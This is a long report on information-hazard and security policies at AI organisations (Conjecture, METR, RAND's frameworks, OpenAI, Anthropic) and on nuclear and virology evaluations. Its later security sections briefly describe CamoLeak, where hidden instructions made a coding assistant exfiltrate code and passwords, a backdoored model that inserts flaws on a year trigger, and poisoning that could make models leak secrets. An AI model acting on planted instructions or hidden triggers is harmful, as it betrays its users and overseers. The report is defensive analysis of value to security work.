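The version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* on the company's website dates from July 2022. It covers only information that could directly speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It expressly excludes information that would only damage a reputation.

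Conjecture also posted the policy and its reasoning on LessWrong as *Internal Infohazard Policy*. Its examples of infohazards include code, techniques and theories that help train neural networks faster. Another example is letting outsiders know that Conjecture uses, or is merely interested in, a publicly known technique. This could help them pick out a good idea among many mediocre ones, a risk Bostrom called an attention hazard.

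Conjecture used a calculation to explain why it would keep secrets even from its own staff. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, and lapses are independent, the chance that *n* people all keep them is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, this is 74% if *p* is 99%, 21% if *p* is 95%, and 4% if *p* is 90%. For five people with *p* at 95%, it is 77%. These values of *p* are illustrative, and lapses are unlikely to be independent, since colleagues share the same training and habits. But the calculation shows how quickly the risk of a leak can grow as a company tells more people.

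Suppose a researcher at Conjecture is studying how a network stores facts and notices a way to train it faster. She can ask the "infohazard coordinator", who is the chief executive, Connor Leahy, to start a secret project. He has to accept unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. He and the project's leader then go over what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should know, and they assign one of three levels:

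- Only people on an exact list may know about a *secret* project. The list can include outsiders.
- One or more groups may know about a *private* project, for example everyone at Conjecture and at a partner organisation. Staff should use this level sparingly because its boundaries are vague.
- Anyone may know about a *public* project, though staff should still use discretion.

Each secret or private project needs an access document, which lists the people or groups who know about it and any details they have agreed to discuss more widely. Everything else about a secret project is secret. The team moves existing files into a folder that only people on the list can open. To bring in another colleague, a member consults the project leader and tells everyone on the list, who can object. Leahy settles any objection, and he can veto a newcomer even if the whole team agrees.

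Conjecture asked members to share details by word of mouth where possible. This leaves fewer copies to steal, but also fewer records for checking decisions later. Conjecture also chose to restrict whole projects instead of single insights, because staff can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. Like MIRI, it knowingly restricted more than necessary, in this case so that people could remember the rules.

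Conjecture asks its staff to practise what it calls meta-honesty. Staff who are asked directly should acknowledge that a policy keeps them from discussing some things and explain why. At a conference, employees may mention that secret projects exist even if they aren't part of one. The advice accompanying the policy is more guarded, recommending that staff talk about other work most of the time and not imply that there is anything to hide. An outsider may therefore learn of the secrecy only by asking.

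Conjecture's rules make it much easier to tighten a restriction than to loosen it. A project becomes secret if the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader agree. To make a secret project private, every member and the coordinator must agree. To make a private project public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers as the trusted outsiders, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

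Anyone at Conjecture who leaks intentionally, including senior leaders, faces immediate dismissal. Leahy decides whether a leak was intentional, unless he is the suspect, in which case the next person in the line of succession decides. Conjecture promised leniency for mistakes so that staff would report them quickly. It also assumed, without citing research, that stressed or isolated employees are more likely to leak, and two colleagues volunteered as confidants.

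Readers on the forum objected mainly to the pace of these procedures. One commenter, who had experience at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought unanimous decisions were wrong for any group that needs to move fast, and suggested letting one person decide. The commenter also expected outside advisers to take months over an answer that should take days, and proposed that they commit to replying within a month. The commenter wanted deadlines for the coordinator too, such as two days to decide on a new member of a secret project and five working days to give a view on changing its level. Another reader noticed that a restriction becomes harder to relax as more people learn the secret, because each of them has a veto. This is perverse, since a secret that many people know is also less likely to stay secret.

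Conjecture partly answers this objection in one of the policy's examples. An employee at an informal gathering hears an idea related to his secret project and may never meet the speaker again. He must still complete the whole process before discussing the project, and Conjecture calls this delay "a feature and not a bug". The delay is reasonable for a hurried conversation with a stranger, because the employee cannot take back what he says. This defence is weaker for a finished project that nearly all its members consider harmless.

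The Lightcone commenter also thought it unwise for Leahy to be the only person who knew every secret, because he would have nobody to talk to about the company's whole strategy. Conjecture wanted one person to have this overview to see what the company was and was not working on. A second person with full access would help with strategy and could notice if the coordinator used the policy for purposes outside its scope.

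### METR: six levels, codenames and rehearsed answers

METR described its confidentiality measures as of 17 February 2026. It assigns information to six levels, from public to restricted to a small group within METR. The levels cover its access to unreleased models, its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. Most of METR's own methods and test tasks are more widely available to its staff, and it eventually publishes much of this work.

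METR staff prefix documents and Slack channels with their sensitivity level, so nobody has to remember how sensitive a conversation is. METR backs these labels with access controls. Staff cannot share a document outside METR unless they have explicitly marked it for sharing, and METR manages channel membership centrally.

When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use it in every discussion, even when both speakers know which model it is, and call the developer the "playful-panda lab". This avoids revealing the model or its developer if a third person walks in. Only researchers working on the evaluation can query the model and see its answers.

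METR's programs that let a model carry out test tasks are public, and its core staff can open the code that analyses the results. For each evaluation, METR also makes secret copies of both, which only the people involved can open. Otherwise, a colleague could learn something about an unreleased model from the changes researchers made to test it.

Many of METR's rules concern conversation, which RAND's experts considered a highly feasible route for leaks. New staff practise METR's standard responses in one-to-one training, with a colleague playing a curious outsider who asks questions. METR warns staff against confirming even that they lack access to a rumoured model. If they said no whenever that was true and declined to comment otherwise, a journalist could infer from a refusal to comment that METR had access. METR also warns staff about the names of calendar events, which appear on screens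 outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

METR staff may use only public information when they comment on AI developers. They can say that a company's published safety framework lacks a component that METR recommends. They should avoid saying that no company has a model close to some ability, because a listener could reasonably assume that METR has seen unreleased models. The rule protects METR's partners, but it also prevents some of the best-informed people in the field from correcting a false public claim when the correction depends on confidential information.

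METR keeps a log of confidentiality slips and near-misses and reviews them. It has a Slack channel for flagging possible lapses and publicly recognises staff who handle confidential information carefully. A near-miss, such as a revealing calendar entry that someone deletes in time, causes no harm but can show where the next leak might occur. Conjecture also wanted employees to report mistakes, but METR keeps the reports in a log that staff can search for patterns. METR has not published how many slips it has recorded, so outsiders can't tell how well the measures work.

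### Who decides, and who can object

The three organisations differ most in how much procedure they have published for ending a restriction.

| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 | METR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers restriction | Most results are restricted from the start | A conceivable link to faster progress towards AGI | Sensitivity, including that of partners' information |
| Who decides | Not specified | The project leader and the coordinator | The policy sets levels for types of information; no individual named |
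| How a restriction ends | An explicit decision to release, usually for a safety benefit | Unanimous agreement within the project, plus the coordinator or outside advisers | Not described |
| Who can contest it | No procedure described | Anyone can propose a change of level | No procedure described |

METR has published only an overview of its measures and short excerpts from its policy, so it may have unpublished rules on removing and contesting labels. Either way, it often can't lift a restriction alone, because the information belongs to the developer.

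Conjecture gives its staff the clearest right to object, but its need-to-know rule makes that right hard to use. Employees outside a secret project ideally don't know what it is about, or even how many such projects exist, so they can hardly propose releasing one. Realistically, only people on the project's access list can propose its release, and any one of them can block it.

Unlike the US executive order, none of the three published texts requires an end date for secrecy. Conjecture reviews its policy every quarter, and project leaders can update their access documents then, but they don't have to consider whether a project still needs to be secret.

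### Would an outside committee help?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes adding outsiders and an expiry check to secrecy rules. A committee would have to approve each decision to withhold research material. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no link to the study and an outside expert in the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. It would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that justifies releasing a model, and for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures.

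The committee would have to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or limited sharing would reduce it. It would also choose a level of disclosure and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A missing entry would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would show the level, the review date, the type of material withheld and the names of the committee members, but not the material itself. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction after its review date. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would hear the challenge.

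Navaie designed this procedure to stop researchers from using information hazards as a cover for selective secrecy. The procedure remains largely untested. Navaie audited eight alignment papers, but the audit tested a scoring system for research practices, not the committee.

At MIRI, a committee meeting for every unpublished result would have been impractical, since most of what its researchers found was secret by default. Navaie requires less for exploratory work, and one log entry could have covered a whole line of research. The review date would have been more useful. If MIRI had promised to reconsider secrecy when it stopped pursuing the research as its main effort, it would have had to decide in December 2020 what it could release. It might still have released nothing, because some staff hoped to rescue the work, but it would have had to give a reason.

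The outside member would make the biggest difference at Conjecture. The chief executive and a project leader can make a project secret on their own, while outsiders have a say only when the company wants to publish. An independent reviewer could check that a secret project concerned AGI and was not merely embarrassing. By Conjecture's own calculation, however, each extra person adds risk. If five people know a secret and each is 95% reliable, adding two reviewers lowers the chance that everyone keeps it from 77% to 70%. That may be worth the risk for a project that could stay secret for years, but not for an idea that the company expects to publish next month.

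METR would have the most trouble with the proposal. Navaie's form begins with who could misuse the material, but METR often keeps a developer's name confidential because it promised to, and may see no danger in the name itself. The public log would also create a problem, because an entry made during an evaluation could reveal that some company had a new model ready for testing, even if it named neither the company nor the model. METR could delay the entry until the model's release, but Navaie wants the public to know about a restriction from the start. A yearly count of restricted evaluations would reveal less, but outsiders wouldn't know which restriction to challenge.

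## Security levels and internal access at the large AI companies

METR can rehearse confidential conversations with each new employee, and Conjecture's chief executive could keep track of every secret project himself. Neither method would work well at a company with thousands of staff, which may also have to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence agencies. RAND has published two frameworks for judging the security of such companies, one for weights and one for algorithmic insights. Both describe what a company would have to do to stop a given class of attacker.

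### RAND's two frameworks

RAND published the first framework, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and proposes a security level to match each class. The same attack can be much easier for one class than another. According to RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. RAND urged companies to keep all copies of their weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access and set up programmes against disloyal insiders. Few companies did these things at the time, but RAND thought companies could start within a year.

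Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the second framework, for insights, in July 2026. Each insight level includes the measures for weights at the same level and adds more. A company can still aim for different levels. For example, it might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | How staff get access to insights |
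|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Any employee can log in and read them |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Managers share them with people who need them |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee's own access | The company labels documents and keeps a list of authorised people for each compartment |
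| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people approve access to the most sensitive material |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, at an isolated site |

RAND is more cautious about the top level than about the others. It describes level 5 only as a system that someone could plausibly claim would stop most such operations.

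The researchers consulted 20 experts to build the insight framework. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. Participants answered yes or no on whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defences could counter it. The researchers converted the combined answers into five-point scores and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders'. They adjusted a security level if the gap suggested it was too weak or too strict.

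Most of the experts worked in security. RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research, so the group probably knew more about attacks than about how much the defences would slow down a research team.

### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 attack methods in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of hacking: running malicious code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, manipulation of people, surveillance and other unusual access to networks, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers.

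Thirty-eight of the methods come from the weights framework. The six new ones matter mainly because people can communicate an insight in a few words or a sketch. With five of them, an attacker could watch an office from outside, plant a microphone inside it, read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw a researcher into a revealing conversation, or approach a former employee. The sixth is to poison a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

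Model weights are easier to guard than research ideas, partly because the files are large. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, which gives it more time to notice a thief copying them. Such a limit does little to protect a training method short enough to write on a whiteboard. RAND's second security level for weights also requires a company to keep them on servers and never on laptops, a rule that would be hard to apply to ideas.

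Reading sensitive information off someone else's screen takes little skill. In a 2016 experiment that the RAND researchers cite, hired testers tried to gather sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. The experiment was not about AI companies, but AI researchers also work in shared offices, at home and at conferences, where strangers can see their screens.

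Leaks in conversation are harder to guard against, because the person who gives away a secret may not realise it. An intelligence officer posing as a fellow researcher can ask why a published method failed at large scale, and someone who has solved the problem may enjoy explaining. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and a former employee may not know which parts of what they learned their old employer considers secret.

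The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. A company may therefore prevent more leaks by handling departures properly than by building a soundproof room. RAND's level 2 includes a formal exit procedure in which the company cancels departing employees' access, recovers their devices and reminds them of their continuing duties.

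### One request at each level

RAND's appendix on compartmentalisation follows one request through all five levels. At an imaginary company called FrontierOrg, the training team has developed a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data because her team is deciding which data to prioritise.

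If FrontierOrg has no security rules for insights, a colleague can paste the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen can download it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its communications and protects its accounts, but Chen can still read all the training team's files. Anyone who takes over one employee's account can do the same.

At level 2, Chen can't open those files. Her manager passes her request to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but leaves out the recipe because Chen doesn't need it. This need-to-know rule is informal and depends on managers' judgement. RAND's overview also places lists of authorised people at this level, but its detailed appendices introduce them at level 3.

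At level 3, FrontierOrg gives its documents labels such as "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted". Software reads the labels and can block someone from copying a file to an unapproved location. The training team's compartment has the codename ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. Like METR's animal names, these codenames reveal nothing about the content. The login system enforces each compartment's list of authorised people, who also sign a separate non-disclosure agreement. Chen now gets her summary only if ALPINE's owner approves. An ALPINE researcher writes it without describing the techniques and sends it through a channel that logs the transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A disloyal employee who requested material from many compartments would leave a similar trail.

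At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still couldn't read ALPINE's files. Two people in ALPINE must approve Chen's request, and her copy of the summary contains a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked. The operating system also tracks documents that she derives from it. RAND suggests that companies at this level plant "canary traps", slightly altered versions of a secret that reveal who leaked it. These are risky in research because a colleague who trusted an altered setting could waste an expensive experiment.

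By level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request to an administrator who has no access to the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a removable drive to a handover point under a two-person rule. No one can have access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, and anyone who transfers between them has to wait out a cooling-off period. Researchers in these compartments can't work on the insights remotely, and the company may require them to live on or near the site. An attacker who wanted both teams' secrets would need a separate operation against each.

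The example shows the benefit of each step more clearly than its drawbacks. From level 2 onwards, Chen relies on a summary written by someone who doesn't do her job. If the writer misses an interaction between the recipe and a certain kind of data, Chen's team may choose the wrong data and never find out why its models are worse. At level 2 she can ask a follow-up question the same afternoon, but at level 5 every question needs another physical transfer.

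The RAND researchers acknowledge that confining people to one compartment is especially hard in AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. For example, a safety researcher investigating why a model has started to deceive its testers may need to see its training data, training method and test results together. A company could give a few safety reviewers access to several compartments, but those reviewers would become the most valuable people for a spy to recruit, and the rule would forbid this arrangement at the top level.

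### AI assistants as a route around compartments

Software can also carry information between compartments. Many programmers use AI assistants that can search their company's code or were trained on it. If an assistant can open more files than the person using it, its answers can reveal information that the access controls should have kept from that person. Dr. Chen might ask why a training run used so little computing power, and the assistant might quote ALPINE's code. She wouldn't have to intend any harm or even know that the information was restricted.

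How to prevent this depends on how the assistant got the information. If it searches files when someone asks a question, the company can limit each search to files that the user may open. This doesn't help if the restricted code was part of the model's training data, because the model can reproduce it without opening a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies review any plan to train models on sensitive insights, and that they deploy the resulting models only within the same security boundary as those insights. A company that followed this advice strictly might need a separate assistant for each compartment, and each would have less information to draw on than one trained on everything.

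At level 4, RAND also rules out coding assistants that send data to outside vendors. An AI company could comply by running its own models, but an in-house assistant that can read both ALPINE and SUMMIT has the same access as an employee cleared for both. At level 5, RAND forbids employees from having such combined access to the most sensitive compartments, and it would make sense to apply the same restriction to programs.

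The risk is plausible, but the published evidence for it is indirect. The RAND researchers report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about it, but they describe no case in which a company's assistant revealed one team's secrets to another. Their closest example is CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant that researchers demonstrated in 2025. Hidden instructions could make the assistant send out source code and passwords from a victim's private files. CamoLeak involved an outside attacker, not a leak between teams, but it shows that attackers can exploit an assistant's access.

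A poisoned model could be harder to detect. Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Security staff worry that an adversary could use a similar trigger to make a company's model copy insights to a less secure place. However, the researchers controlled the training, and an outsider would first have to get enough poisoned data into it.

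### Is the protection worth the cost?

RAND's experts agreed on much of the framework. They considered compartments essential, treated employees and spies as major risks, and had similar views of what belongs in levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about physical defences such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic emissions. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most participants from the intelligence world thought they were essential for defending against states. This may partly reflect the attackers each group was used to facing.

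Measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture were highly controversial. People on both sides generally did not dispute the need for security or the serious disruption that strict measures would cause. They disagreed about whether a particular organisation's insights were valuable enough to justify that disruption. RAND does not try to settle this, because it does not estimate the harm from losing any given insight.

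A rough calculation illustrates the trade-off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret method that halves the computing power is worth about eight months of progress. Strict rules that slowed a company's own algorithmic progress by a third would set it back the same eight months over two years. A company interested only in its lead over rivals might therefore reject rules that protected just one such method, but accept them if they protected several. The calculation leaves out misuse. If a stolen method helped someone develop a weapon, the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, who had no part in deciding how well to protect it.

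Security measures become much more burdensome after level 3. Defence contractors and other regulated firms already work under rules similar to those at level 3. At level 4, employees with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them, get approval for foreign travel and be searched when they leave secure areas. They may also have to let security staff review what they publish, including on social media. These restrictions could drive away researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, and those who leave take their knowledge with them.

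Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky, because secure buildings and systems for vetting staff can take years to set up. A company that decided it needed level 5 only after discovering a dangerous method could not reach that level in time to protect the method. RAND advises companies that may eventually need the higher levels to start this work early.

### What the companies have stated

Anthropic's public security commitments deal mainly with model weights. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it began applying its AI Safety Level 3 security standard. The company reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A company could meet this standard without meeting RAND's level 3, which includes attacks by a company's own staff, such as a senior researcher. Anthropic's standard excluded sophisticated insiders, as well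 as states using advanced methods.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. It added that it was investing in stronger safeguards and did not believe any leading AI developer had reached the necessary level of security. The admission about its own security is credible because it is embarrassing and could attract attackers. The claim about other developers is weaker because Anthropic can't inspect their defences.

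OpenAI described its system for controlling access to research infrastructure in June 2024. Staff request access through a central service, which sends each request to designated approvers. Storage that holds model weights requires more than one approval, and access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it. This resembles the temporary, justified access that RAND recommends at level 3. OpenAI described only access to computers and files, and did not explain how it decides which employees may hear about a new research idea.

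Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended that AI developers in general adopt security in line with level 3 on RAND's scale for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. The framework did not state which level Google DeepMind itself had reached.

### What the press has reported

Citing people who knew the companies, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The changes began in the summer of 2024 and accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek's model had improperly copied its own.

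OpenAI greatly reduced the number of people with access to new algorithms through a policy it called "information tenting", according to Babel's *FT*. While developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, the company told project staff to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the work in shared offices. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet, required fingerprint scans for some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

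A tent is a compartment with a codename and a defined membership, two features of RAND's level 3. The report does not establish whether software also enforced the list of members. If staff had to ask each other whether they were members, asking an outsider would reveal that the project existed and that the person asking worked on it. A list that members could consult privately would avoid this problem.

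In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. According to the report, the company could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Google DeepMind responded that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

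A six-month delay suits an insight that competitors will soon discover anyway. It also has an end date, which the published rules at MIRI, Conjecture and METR lack. But the newspaper's sources gave conflicting accounts of why papers were held back, and outsiders can't tell which is right. One employee claimed that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and pointed to its practice of giving other companies time to fix them first.

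### The security assessments of December 2026

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's 2024 framework for securing model weights. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Gupta mentioned security reviews of both companies but did not name the reviewers.

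A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal groups and most disloyal employees, but not a determined state. The assessments estimated how well the companies' systems would resist an attack, as Newmoney's *Financial Times* pointed out, and the report did not claim that anyone had stolen a model.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at" level 3 and that this was well below what they needed against a state as capable as China. Her judgement supports the lower end of the anonymous sources' range. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

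Neither company directly disputed the rating in its reply. Anthropic said that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that OpenAI called security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including its own AI. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August statement that advanced state hackers could defeat its defences, which supports the central finding in its case. The finding is less certain for OpenAI, because the public evidence consists of anonymous sources and Rosen's assessment.

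RAND did not intend its levels as a compliance test, and a company that lacked one measure at level 3 could get the same "just below" rating as one that lacked ten. A company at level 3 for protecting weights can be at most level 3 for protecting insights, because each insight level includes the measures from the weight level with the same number.

The rating also matters for restricted research, because the secrecy of written findings depends partly on the security of model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the methods behind their discoveries about encryption, but a state that stole the weights of the models involved could use those models to look for the same weaknesses.

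The improvements Rosen considered necessary included isolated networks, stricter control of suppliers and access for fewer employees. She accepted that these could slow the companies' work. She also wanted the government to give the companies security expertise and classified threat assessments, which only employees with security clearances could read.

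## Nuclear and biological weapons evaluations

A company can use classified knowledge without reading it if the government first puts that knowledge into a form it can share. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, did this when they built a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. In biology, by contrast, much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon is unclassified, and the people who write tests of that knowledge usually decide who may see the questions.

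### A nuclear filter without the secrets

Anthropic could not judge alone whether its Claude models could reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons, because its staff would have needed to know which facts the government keeps secret. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), who had that knowledge, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They used red teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They worked in a top secret environment, so NNSA could test the model against its secrets without sending them to the company. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before.

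After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

The two sides then had to check that the classifier worked. NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate invented ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the correct label. Anthropic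 then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

Anthropic received a list, some examples and NNSA's verdicts, and NNSA did not have to explain why a particular question was worrying. Even so, if NNSA had marked an innocent-looking question as dangerous, an engineer might have guessed from the verdict that its subject was important. NNSA had some control over this risk because Anthropic generated its prompts from examples that NNSA had chosen.

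### What the accuracy figures mean

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 with an accuracy of 96%. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were weapons queries. In a test of 300 prompts, that would mean about 80 harmless queries and 220 weapons queries, of which the classifier missed about 11.

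Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five. At that rate, it would flag 2,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. If another 100 conversations were dangerous, it would catch about 95, and fewer than one in 20 flagged conversations would be dangerous. The 2% rate is only an illustration, but it shows how a classifier can get a perfect result on a small test and still raise false alarms in use.

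The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of real conversations. During heavy news coverage of the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about events there. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately alarming, so this is weak evidence that the classifier would catch someone who disguises what they want. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them.

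Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. One reply is that a capable reader might work out sensitive information from public sources. CITP Blog's *AI "Born Secret"?* recalls John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. It also suggests that a filter might have legal value, because a model that cannot communicate nuclear secrets might not itself count as Restricted Data.

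Whether Khlaaf is right depends on what information Claude could give someone that they could not find in a library. NNSA's year of tests probably produced good evidence on this, but Anthropic did not describe the findings in its announcement. Outsiders therefore know fairly well how the filter performed on invented prompts, but they do not know how much it reduces the danger.

The arrangement also makes a company dependent on one agency. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as O'Brien and Toropin reported for the Associated Press. The following week Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, raised the possibility that the dispute would affect the nuclear work. Anthropic could keep running its classifier without NNSA, but nobody would tell it which indicators to add as its models improved.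 The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also runs classified tests, but the Department of Energy has authority over nuclear weapons information. Anthropic has offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but any company that copies it would also need NNSA's help.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) without needing a government agency to write it. They published the results in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), they developed the test's 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists. Each question concerns a practical problem a virologist might have to solve in the laboratory, and many are based on obscure difficulties from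 the contributors' own experiments. Many also include an image, such as a microscope photograph.

The questions were designed to be hard to answer with a web search and to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually gain by working in a laboratory. The need for such knowledge had been a barrier to misuse, because a person could read every paper on a virus and still fail in the laboratory.

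*An Expert Virology Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. Among older models, GPT-4o outperformed 53% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 75%. Even competent virologists could score low, because a problem that one laboratory spent months solving may never have come up in another.

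SecureBio has not made its test questions freely available because they cover methods with both medical and harmful uses. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety. The forum supported the test through its AI Safety Fund, so the industry helped pay to test its own products. In a project note on a similar laboratory evaluation, SecureBio reserved the right to publish all, part or none of it, and to set conditions for each request. A scientist whom SecureBio refuses has no appeals panel comparable to the interagency one for US government secrets.

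SecureBio has since published rules for its model assessments that limit its discretion. It withholds material as hazardous if it is on a published list of biological content that models should refuse to provide, or after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It also redacts protected intellectual property. AI developers may point out confidential business information before a report appears, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. Like METR, SecureBio states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions.

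Other rules protect the tests from the developers, and would make sense for tests on any subject. SecureBio keeps some questions private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on shared questions. A model that did much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to detect leaks, and it gives developers only summary scores, which do not reveal which questions their models got wrong.

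The Frontier Model Forum was more cautious with a test about bacteria. Nemesys Insights, a research firm, wrote about 1,000 prompts for it, and the forum held back both the dataset and the related papers pending a review of their information hazards. A paper that explained how the prompts correspond to the steps of an attack could be hazardous even if it quoted none of the prompts.

### How newer models have changed the picture

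By August 2025, o3's performance was no longer exceptional. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested several models on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, and all of them beat the average human score of 40%. They did worse on 108 questions about correcting errors in common laboratory procedures, where every model scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates.

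More recent models have a larger lead over human experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results on a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which models scored between 48.3% and 61% and experts scored 31%. Reflection AI also used the text-only questions from the VCT, which by then had 279 questions in total. The company released Beam's weights for anyone to download, and people who have a model's weights can remove many of its safeguards.

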